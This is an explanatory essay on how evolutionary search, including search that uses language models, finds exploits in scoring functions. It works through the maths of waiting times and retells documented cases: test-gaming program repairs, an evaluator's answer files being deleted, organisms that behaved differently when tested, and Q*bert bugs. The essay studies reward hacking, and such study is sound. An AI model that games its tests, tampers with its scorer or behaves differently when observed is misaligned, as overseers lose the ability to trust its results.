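# Digital evolution and language-model evolutionary search as evidence that blind selection finds exploits

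## How evolution in a computer works, and what counts as an exploit

In digital evolution, a computer program holds a collection of candidates, which may be other programs, the settings of a neural network or the body plans of simulated animals. It makes altered copies of them and tests the copies, and the test results determine which ones it copies next. Engineers use the method to design lenses, robot gaits and software repairs, and biologists use it to watch evolution happen in hours. More recently, researchers have used language models (neural networks trained to continue text and computer code) to write the altered copies.

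The method also has a long record of producing candidates that score well but fail at the job. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) published 32 first-hand stories of results that surprised the experimenters. They thought the most common surprise was probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. They chose the stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories establish that such results happen but give very little indication of how often. Some of them sound like accounts of cheating or of lying to an inspector.

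### One generation, step by step

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. Replication means copying a data structure in memory. Variation means the changes that make a copy differ from its parent. Selection, or the filter, is the rule by which the program keeps and copies some candidates and not others. In engineering, the filter usually relies on a fitness function, which gives each candidate a score. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before it falls. The scorer applies the fitness function and can be code, a simulator, a model or a person.

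Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately plain version to evolve neural networks that play Atari video games, with the game score as fitness. Each network had more than four million adjustable numbers. One generation goes like this:

1. Score all N candidates.
2. Take the T highest scorers as parents.
3. Pick a parent at random, copy it, and add a little noise to every number in the copy: θ′ = θ + σε. Here θ is the parent's list of numbers, ε is a list of random draws from a bell curve, and σ sets how large the changes are. Do this N − 1 times.
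4. Fill the last place with an unaltered copy of the best candidate, so that a bad round of noise cannot lose it.
5. Start again with the new population.

The score in step 1 is the only part of this loop that reflects what the designer wants. If N is 1,000, as in the Atari runs, and T is 20, each parent produces about 50 altered copies. If one candidate has a trick that outscores everything else, the next generation contains roughly 50 of its offspring plus the unaltered original. If just 19 of those offspring can still do the trick, they and the original take all 20 parent places, and every candidate in the following generation descends from that original. A trick can therefore spread from one candidate to the whole population in two generations, and the arithmetic is the same whether the trick is a good way of playing or exploits a flaw in the scoring.

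The Atari runs lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations of a thousand candidates each, or roughly 350,000 to 1.8 million candidates per run. This is cumulative selection, in which each round builds on what the last one kept. One-shot filtering is simpler: it draws many independent candidates and keeps the best, with no inheritance. On two games, Skiing and Venture, the evolved networks beat the final score of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, in the first generation, which amounts to taking the best of a thousand random networks. On Zaxxon they needed 29 generations. Some high scores are evidently common enough for one-shot filtering to find, while others need cumulative selection, and there is no obvious reason why exploits should be different.

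### Selection without a written score

A search under a fitness function resembles horse breeding, where a person decides which animals to mate. Lehman, Clune and colleagues call this artificial selection and contrast it with open-ended systems, which have no explicit fitness function and no target. In these systems, programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves become common.

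In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray described a system of this kind called Tierra. Ray put one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself, in a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Its descendants filled the block. A routine called the reaper then began deleting programs, mostly old or error-prone ones, while the system occasionally flipped bits at random. Ray argued that selection by a criterion fixed in advance can never be as creative, because it gives the organisms no freedom to find their own ways of succeeding.

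Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. One kind began with a single flipped bit, which made a program measure itself as 45 instructions long and copy only that much into its offspring. The offspring lacked a copying routine and ran a neighbor's instead. Blind copying errors are enough to explain how soon parasites appeared. Each instruction is five bits long, and copying flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so any given bit flipped about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy took about 813 executed instructions, so the wait for a particular flip was about four to ten million instructions. Background bit flips shorten the wait, and other mutations may also lead to parasites.

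The two kinds of system overlap. Tierra's designer still chose how much processor time a program got for its size, and that setting determined whether evolution favored large or small programs. Avida, a later platform, combines the two kinds on purpose. Its programs copy themselves, but they get extra processor time for doing tasks that the researcher defines, such as adding two numbers, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains. When a researcher rewards a task, they want a particular result, and a program can get the reward without producing that result.

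### Blind variation

Biologists call mutation blind even when some mutations are more likely than others, though people often take the word to mean that all are equally likely. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates the two ideas with a definition from Elliott Sober. Let u be the chance that variant A mutates into variant a, v the chance of the reverse, and w fitness. Mutation is directed if u is greater than v *because* w(a) is greater than w(A). Otherwise it is undirected, or blind. A useful mutation can therefore be far more common than its reverse and still be blind, as long as its usefulness is not what makes it more common.

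The noise in the Atari experiment passes this test, since the computer draws ε without using the score. Tierra's bit flips also pass, even though they make some changes more likely than others. Four of the five possible single-bit changes to a "do nothing" instruction turn it into a different kind of instruction, and the fifth turns it into the other version of "do nothing".

Variation can also be directed to different degrees. If the process that makes variants were perfectly coupled to the process that judges them, selection would have nothing left to do. Kronfeldner points out that partial coupling still leaves variants for selection to filter out.

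Replacing random mutation with a language model can produce partial coupling. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues used a model trained on human programmers' edits and the short messages describing them. The search gives the model a program and a message asking for a small change, and the model writes the edit. In one test, the researchers planted up to five bugs in a short function and asked for a single mutation that fixed them all. With five bugs, random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the model could fix them. The model's edits tend toward working code, presumably because human edits do. This bias alone need not make the edits directed in Kronfeldner's sense, since she distinguishes a bias left by past selection from the influence of the present selective environment. But the present environment usually does influence the edits through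 the prompt, which typically contains the candidate and the task instructions, according to *When Large Language Models Meet Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024). The model can then aim its edits at the task, or at the scorer if it can also read the scorer's code.

### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a way of getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers who train AI systems on rewards call much the same thing reward hacking or specification gaming. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, define it as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They describe two overlapping kinds. In one, the score is flawed, and the remedy is to change what earns points. In the other, the score may be reasonable but the environment has a glitch or a missing constraint, and the remedy is to fix the environment. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since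 the score and the environment together define the task.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, r*, which nobody can measure directly, from the substitute that the training process uses, r̃. When r̃ ranks outcomes in a different order from r*, some candidates may score high on r̃ and low on r*. These candidates are exploits, and a strong search for high r̃ will tend to find them. This is one form of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). Scores are prone to this problem because they discard information. For example, a test that checks only whether a list is out of order gives full marks to an empty list as well as a correctly sorted one. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report that an evolved "repair" to a sorting program returned an empty list every time.

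The definition depends on what the designer wanted, which designers do not always know beforehand. One evolutionary search for optical lenses produced a system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 meters thick. The system met the formal specification because nobody had thought to rule out such a lens. Other surprises are welcome, such as the move that broke the conventions of Go and helped the program AlphaGo win a game in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Calling something an exploit is therefore a judgment, and a count of exploits is only as good as the rule used to identify them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, lists what a defensible report should state: the unit it counts, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for identifying exploits,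 and whether the behavior persists once someone closes the loophole. Most of the older anecdotes meet perhaps one or two of these requirements.

### A scale of strategic-looking behavior

Some exploits look much more cunning than others. The table sorts into five steps the behavior that looks strategic, meaning that an observer would describe it as planned or deceptive, whether or not anything planned it. The examples for steps 1 to 4 come from Lehman, Clune and colleagues. The example for step 5 comes from Dharna and colleagues and involves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) rather than evolution.

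| Step | Behavior | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satisfying the letter of the score | Simulated creatures, scored on average speed over the ground, grew tall and fell over |
| 2 | Using a bug in the environment | Swimming creatures twitched small body parts, and errors in the simulated physics pushed them along |
| 3 | Changing or disabling the scorer | A program deleted the files of correct answers, after which every candidate got a perfect score |
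| 4 | Behaving differently when tested | Self-copying programs stopped copying themselves in the test environment and resumed outside it |
| 5 | Misleading another agent | A robot claw hovered between the camera and an object, so that human judges thought it had grasped it |

Wang and colleagues instead order exploits by what the system attacks, from surface features of an answer up to the surrounding environment, with the rewriting of tests at the top. On the scale used here, rewriting tests is only step 3, below behavior that depends on who is looking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents that use software tools, separates tampering with the evaluation from attempts to crash it; both belong to step 3. Its category of special-casing visible checks is harder to place. A program with memorized answers to the public tests satisfies the letter of the score, while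 one that looks at a file's name and acts on it is already at step 4. The claw also fits more than one step, because human approval was its score. A case that fits several steps counts at the highest one the evidence supports.

The scale describes behavior and implies no intention. An example of step 4 comes from Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, who wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from getting faster at copying themselves. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, so mutants that happened to stop copying when they met those inputs survived, while fast mutants that kept copying were removed. The organisms looked as if they were playing dead, but the explanation doesn't require a program to represent the test, Ofria, or its own survival. A population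 also doesn't have to go through the steps in order. The program that deleted the answer files turned up after several generations, and deleting a file is simple for a program to do.

With this scale, we can ask fairly precisely how many trials (scored candidates) it takes to reach each step, and whether selection or the source of variation is responsible for getting there. With bit flips and random noise, it is selection, because the variation carries no information about the score. With language models the question is open, and answering it takes an experiment that separates the two. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) reports one half of that experiment, with selection switched off. A language model edited a small program 300 times in a row, and the experiment accepted every valid edit, whatever its effect. A typical chain passed through about 10 distinct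 program structures, compared with about 143 for random mutation from the same starting programs. When the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", the model's count rose to about 140.

So a language model is much more likely to write some programs than others, even when scores play no part. Gurkan and colleagues counted structures rather than exploits, but the same design would work for exploits. If a model's edits tamper with a scorer about as often with the filter off as with it on, the tampering came from the model.

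## How many trials a filter needs to find a rare exploit

Suppose one altered copy in every 100,000 contains a working exploit that outscores everything else in the population. Selection can't favor the exploit until it appears, so the total time is the wait for the first copy plus the time that copy takes to spread.

### The wait for the first copy

Let u be the chance that a given offspring contains the exploit, and N the number of offspring per generation. The chance that one offspring lacks the exploit is 1 − u, and the chance that all N lack it is (1 − u)^N, which is about 1 − Nu when Nu is small. Each generation therefore has a chance of about Nu of producing the exploit. The average wait is about 1/(Nu) generations, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

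In a search with 200 offspring per generation, the filter might keep the best 40 as parents, then replace them with five altered copies of each. If u is 1 in 100,000, Nu is 1/500, so the exploit takes about 500 generations, or 100,000 evaluations (scored candidates), to appear. A larger population shortens the wait in generations but not in evaluations. With 2,000 offspring per generation, the wait is about 50 generations, which is still 100,000 evaluations.

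Individual searches vary a lot around this average. *A waiting time problem arising from the study of multi-stage carcinogenesis* (Durrett, Schmidt and Schweinsberg, 2009) models how long a population of cells takes to collect the mutations that lead to cancer. In the model, the wait for the first mutation follows an exponential distribution with rate Nu. With that distribution, one search in 20 in the example finds the exploit within about 26 generations, half find it within about 350, and one in 20 still lacks it after 1,500. A single fast discovery is therefore weak evidence that an exploit is common.

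A clean run is weak evidence too. If n independent candidates contain no exploit, any u up to about 3/n remains plausible, since a rate of 3/n would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. For example, a thousand clean candidates can't rule out a rate of 1 in 400, and at that rate 100,000 candidates would include about 250 exploits even without selection. Searches of that size are ordinary. The shortest of the Atari runs scored roughly 350,000 candidates, which would give a 97% chance of at least one exploit if u were 1 in 100,000.

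### How fast it spreads

The first candidate with the exploit takes one of the 40 parent places and leaves five copies. If every copy keeps the exploit, those five become parents and leave 25 copies, which become parents and leave 125. Those 125 are more than enough to fill the 40 parent places, so the exploit goes from one parent to all 40 in three generations. One generation later, every candidate has it.

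Takeover time is the time until the whole population consists of copies of the best candidate. *Popular Evolutionary Algorithm Variants* (2014), a set of lecture slides adapted from a textbook by Eiben and Smith, gives a formula from Goldberg and Deb: ln λ / ln(λ/μ), where λ is the number of offspring and μ the number of parents. For 200 offspring and 40 parents, it comes to 3.3 generations. If a candidate's chance of being a parent is proportional to its score, the slides instead give λ ln λ, or about 1,060 generations, though an exploit that multiplied the score many times over would presumably spread faster.

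With the strict filter, more than 99% of the time is spent waiting for the exploit to appear. Someone who inspected the population every 50 generations would probably see nothing wrong at one inspection and the exploit everywhere at the next. Researchers can check this prediction by counting the parents that carry a known exploit in each generation.

### Two steps, and Dawkins's weasel

Suppose the exploit needs two separate changes, each with chance u. If the first change alone doesn't raise the score and the filter discards it, both must occur in the same offspring. The chance of that is u², or 1 in 10 billion, so the wait is 1/(Nu²), or 50 million generations. If the first change does raise the score, the filter keeps it. The wait is then about 1,000 generations, with 500 for the first change, about three for it to spread, and 500 for the second change.

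That saving depends on the short spreading phase, which puts the first change into all 200 offspring so that each can then acquire the second. *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the (μ + λ) EA* (2018) describes the same sequence in a closely related algorithm that also lets parents survive. In a typical run, a further improvement becomes likely only after copies of the best candidate have multiplied.

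For k steps, the number of evaluations is about k/u if every step improves the score and 1/u^k if only the last one does. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that searches for the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel". Each of the phrase's 28 characters can be any of 26 letters or a space, so one-shot filtering would have to draw roughly 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, strings. Dawkins's program started from a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the phrase, and repeated. One run reached the phrase in 43 generations. Even with 1,000 copies per generation, that would be only 43,000 strings.

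Dawkins warned that the program is misleading as a picture of life, because biological evolution has no distant target. A search that finds exploits doesn't have one either. No scorer measures how close a program is to cheating, so cumulative selection builds an exploit only if the partial versions happen to score better. They did for the simulated creatures that scored well by growing tall and falling over, because a slightly taller body falls slightly farther. But half of a command to delete the answer file does not raise the score. An Avida experiment on complex functions showed that intermediate rewards matter for honest solutions too.

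Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* that, without intermediate rewards, the time to find a new biological function can grow exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from any given target at about three quarters of its positions. Once a sequence is closer than that, random changes are more likely to carry it away from the target than toward it. Running many independent searches from a distant starting point does not remove this problem, but repeatedly restarting from a sequence only a few steps from the target does, because one attempt is likely to arrive even though most drift away.

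A filter discards intermediate steps that earn no reward while the current best program keeps producing offspring, so each generation makes 200 new attempts from the same program. The search could slowly find an exploit two unrewarded steps from that program, but one 20 unrewarded steps away would need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

### What the example leaves out

The arithmetic rests on four simplifications, and they don't all err in the same direction.

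The calculation treats u, the chance that a trial produces the exploit, as constant. In a real search, u depends on which programs are the current parents, and it can differ between tasks. Suppose that u is 1 in 50,000 on half of all tasks and zero on the rest. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but half the searches will never find the exploit, and the others will find it in half as many trials, on average.

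It also assumes scores without noise, so the filter always keeps the exploit when it appears. Biological selection is much less reliable. Haldane's formula, which *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* examines, gives a single new mutant a chance of about 2s/ρ² of taking over a large population, where s is its reproductive advantage and ρ² is the variance in how many offspring individuals leave. With an advantage of 1% and a variance of 1, that is 2%. If an exploit had that chance of spreading each time it appeared, it would have to appear 50 times on average, and the wait would grow from 500 generations to 25,000. Noise can also help by letting a useless first step survive until the second occurs. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* reports that random variation in a gene's effects can speed up two-step changes of this kind.

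This estimate also leaves out harmful mutations. If half of all copies break the exploit, each parent that has it passes it on to an average of 2.5 offspring instead of five. The exploit then takes about four generations, rather than three, to fill the parent pool, and there is a 3% chance that the first five copies all fail. This correction is small when each parent leaves several offspring, but it would matter more in a search where each leaves only one or two.

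The largest error probably comes from assuming, as the 50-million-generation figure does, that the filter discards the first change immediately. Many edits to a program leave its score unchanged, for instance because they alter code that never runs, so the filter does not select against them. Such a change arises somewhere in the population Nu times per generation and has a 1/N chance of taking over by luck. N cancels, so one takes over every 1/u generations on average. The wait is therefore about 100,000 generations, 500 times shorter than the earlier figure.

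Larger populations can acquire both mutations sooner, because the second can arise in a family of first mutants that is still small and would otherwise have died out. Durrett and colleagues analyze this case. If N is well above 1/√u but well below 1/u, the average wait is about 1/(Nu√u). They ran 10,000 simulations with 1,000 cells and a 1 in 10,000 chance of each mutation, and the waits followed the predicted distribution, which has an average of 1,000 cell lifetimes. If both mutations had to arise at once, the calculated average would be 100,000 cell lifetimes.

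### When a language model writes the copies

A language model can make u much larger, since programmers have written plenty of code that special-cases a test or returns a fixed answer. If, for illustration, one draft in 200 contained the exploit, the consequences would be large.

| Exploit | u = 1 in 100,000 | u = 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 500 generations (100,000 evaluations) | 1 generation (200 evaluations) |
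| Two steps; the filter discards the first | 50 million generations (10 billion evaluations) | 200 generations (40,000 evaluations) |
| Two steps; the first raises the score | 1,000 generations (200,000 evaluations) | About 5 generations (1,000 evaluations) |

Raising u by a factor of 500 shortens the one-step wait by a factor of 500 and the unrewarded two-step wait by a factor of 250,000. An ordinary search can then find an exploit that random mutation would have taken far too long to find. In the bottom right cell, the wait is so short that most of the five generations are spent spreading the first step.

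At this rate, one-shot filtering would find a one-step exploit about as soon as cumulative selection would. The chance that n independent drafts include at least one exploit is about 1 − e^(−nu), which is 63% for 200 drafts and 95% for 600. The discovery would be due mostly to the model that wrote the drafts. Inheritance would still matter afterward, since it would fill the population with copies of the exploit and let later edits refine them.

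The drafts are probably not independent. Gurkan and colleagues found little variety in a model's unfiltered edits, so 200 drafts may amount to far fewer than 200 separate tries. The model may also write an exploit almost immediately on one task and never on another, in which case an average rate of 1 in 200 would not describe either task.

### Goodhart's law and the pressure of selection

In the cases so far, the exploit has scored higher than every honest candidate. A score can also be only partly misleading, and Goodhart's law is the usual starting point for that case. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, but his law applies to any filter that selects on a proxy, or stand-in for the true objective.

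Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional variant, some of the highest scorers have scores raised by lucky errors. In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes that a strong search reaches. In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal merely share a cause, so raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. Only the adversarial variant involves someone or something trying to exploit the measure, so blind variation plus a filter can produce the other three.

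How many candidates can a filter compare before this becomes a problem? Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked this out for one-shot filtering of answers from a language model. Suppose that the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its mean. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer eventually catches up. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover:

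n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If the means differ by 1 point and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the means differ by 2 points instead, n* is about 3,000. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore greatly increase the number of answers that can be compared safely. Beyond n*, however, further sampling favors wrong answers, and the chance of choosing a correct one eventually falls toward zero. The formula gives only a rough scale, because it leaves out how common correct answers are and real scores may not follow bell curves.

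Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer has at most one turning point as n grows. They call the familiar rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how the proxy relates to the true goal.

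### When a proxy can be hacked at all

The best-known theorem on that relation comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if the available set includes policies π and π′ such that

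J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

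The main theorem covers sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, such a set includes some policy that chooses actions at random, together with every policy made by slightly adjusting its probabilities. On any such set, either two unhackable reward functions rank all policies identically, or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If two such sums rank policies differently, they increase in different directions, so some small adjustment always raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the best proxy reward doesn't avoid this result, because the restricted set still contains an open set.

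For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward function until it reverses the order of two policies. Before the order reverses, two policies must tie, and the reward function at that point is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. Deterministic programs of limited length form a finite set, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to a search over them. But the proxy a designer has already chosen may still be hackable.

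*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies the definition to simulators, where a simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. On large policy sets, such reversals are again essentially unavoidable. Limiting the search to a finite set does not, in general, guarantee avoiding them either, which is a problem for evolving robots in simulated physics.

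All these results concern whether a suitable pair of policies exists. The definition doesn't include N or u, and Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about how optimization proceeds. Two searches could share the same programs, scorer and true goal, with one using random edits with u at 1 in 100,000 and the other using a language model with u at 1 in 200. They would be equally hackable, but the random search would need 500 times as many evaluations to find the exploit. Two reward functions can even be hackable solely because of a policy that scores badly but would be wonderful in reality. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They leave the chance of meeting a given policy to future work.

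Other definitions come closer to what designers worry about, but they still don't account for search time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition ignores trivial disagreements between the two rewards, but it describes the end point of a perfect search, which an actual search may never reach.

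Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand and tested whether optimizing them led to reward hacking. It did in five of nine settings. The other four proxies may well have been hackable in the formal sense, but training did not find a hack.

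## Case reports of evolved programs, bodies and circuits that gamed their scores

Most known cases of an evolutionary search finding an exploit come from two collections of stories. Lehman and colleagues released one of these as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. They asked for anecdotes on digital-evolution mailing lists and made everyone whose story they selected a co-author. Until then the stories had mostly spread by word of mouth. Exploits usually got in the way of what researchers were studying, so they closed the loophole and published only the run that worked.

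In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a sequel that covers all of machine learning. They took 10 of its 26 stories from interviews, blog posts and papers, and they class the other 16 as new, although parts of a few were already public. They posted a call for stories on social media and wrote to researchers who had told them stories before. The call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave reward hacking as an example. Only two of the stories, one about a circuit and one about a controller for a video game, clearly involve evolutionary search without a language model, and both had already been published.

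### Scores that a useless candidate can satisfy

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved them. Some scored well on speed by growing tall and falling over, and some turned somersaults to keep going. A tower that pivots at its base and lands flat moves its midpoint sideways by half its height, so over a trial of ten simulated seconds it averages a twentieth of its height per second. Sims removed the exploit by letting each creature fall and settle before measuring its speed.

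Peter Krcah had more trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures on the maximum height of their center of gravity. This usually produced bodies about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures improved their scores almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third measure.

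A real jump scores well on both of Krcah's measures, but the measures fail because other behaviors can score well too, and selection acts only on the score. Program repair has the same weakness because tests check only a sample of what a program should do. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving altered versions of their code, scores each version by the number of tests it passes. The sorting program that returned an empty list came from an evaluation of GenProg by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A working sort needs many correct instructions, while a single edit may be enough to make a program stop early, so the exploit was probably much more common among the variants than a true repair. A test that the output contained the same items as the input would have rejected it.

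In another GenProg project, the fitness function limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the individual fixes, but they say that researchers eventually got working repairs in such cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior.

The loophole can also be in the test data. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetimes which objects are food and which are poison. They reassigned the labels at random in every generation so that evolution couldn't build the answers in. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could choose correctly just by reversing the result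 of its last choice. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

Expert knowledge is especially easy to leave out of a score. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In a geology project, Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, scoring candidate layouts by a standard criterion from the field. They were delighted with the high scores until an expert saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of rock that no one with experience of seismic data would accept.

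### Bugs in simulators and games

Sims's simulator moved its swimming creatures in short time steps, using a simple approximation that was accurate enough for ordinary movement but built up errors when a body part moved fast. Creatures gained speed from those errors by rapidly twitching a small part. In the jumping trials, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

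Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots. To save computation, their simulator used longer, less accurate time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the longer steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. When the simulator pushed the cells back out, the robots vibrated across the floor. The team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum robot size and changed the rule for the time step.

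In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on an aircraft carrier. Each plane hooked onto a cable, and the software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The forces they created were sometimes too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. Zero force counted as no stress on the plane, hook, cable or pilot, which earned a perfect score. Braking much too hard doesn't take finely tuned settings. If a large share of random controllers did it, u (the chance that a given candidate contains the exploit) was high, which would explain why the search was so fast.

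A similar ease of access probably helped an evolved neural network in a university class tournament the same year. The game was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The network's output format could express moves extremely far away, and it won many games by making one early. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

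### The Q*bert exploits

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s to train neural networks on eight Atari games, including Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Each generation had 798 randomly altered copies of one network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. Each copy played one game, and the algorithm made the next network using a weighted average of the 50 highest scorers' random changes. Each run lasted ten hours on 400 processors.

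The search found two exploits in Q\*bert. In one, the player stops working on the level and lures an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one, so it can keep repeating the trick. Lehman and colleagues instead say that a known bug keeps the game from counting the death. The accounts differ even though the Freiburg group that ran the experiment contributed to both papers.

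The other exploit starts when the player finishes the first level in a particular way. The game then fails to advance to the second level. The platforms blink, and the player gains up to nearly a million points before the time limit while hopping around seemingly at random. The previous best score was around 24,000. Nobody on the team knew why it happened, and Lehman and colleagues say that the game's original developers, who had made a different version, had not known of the bug.

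The network could not do this reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 tests with slightly different openings. Eight scores of nearly a million are enough to explain its average of 263,242. The other two training runs on Q\*bert ended with averages of 16,673 and 5,137, so only one of the three final networks had the exploit. Three runs of a newer evolutionary algorithm on the same game ended at 12,775 or less.

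The million-point exploit must have become established in the last eight hours or so of training. The researchers saved a network from each run after two hours, or after a billion frames of play if that came sooner, and none of the three saved networks averaged more than 8,000 points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say their runs reached up to thousands of generations, and a thousand generations is about 800,000 games.

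A trick spreads differently in this algorithm than in one that copies its parents. The highest scorer of a generation contributes only about 8% of the weighted average, whether it beat the next candidate by ten points or by a million. If one of the 798 copies finds the bug, the next network moves a short way toward that copy and may not be able to exploit the bug itself. The estimate that an exploit takes three generations to fill a pool of 40 parents therefore doesn't apply here. An algorithm of this kind could find an exploit and lose it several times before retaining it.

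People could also disagree about whether the million points were an exploit at all. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted high scores, and they present the bug as a sign of what their algorithm can do, but someone who wanted a network that plays Q\*bert well would call the result a failure. On Seaquest, the same algorithm mostly got stuck on a poor but legitimate strategy of taking the submarine to the bottom and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out.

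### A controller evolved inside a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) evolved a controller in a simulator learned from data. The real game was a Doom scenario in which the player dodges fireballs, and the score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. They trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another, called M, to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. M could then stand in for the game, and they evolved the controller inside it using CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts the shape of its random noise as it goes.

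In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept M's monsters from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers and computed each action as a weighted sum of its inputs. Those inputs included M's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. M had learned from random play, so its predictions were least reliable in situations that random play seldom reached. A controller that steered toward those situations could survive in M and still fail in the real game.

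To remedy this, the researchers made M less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness M adds to each prediction. They evolved controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
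| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

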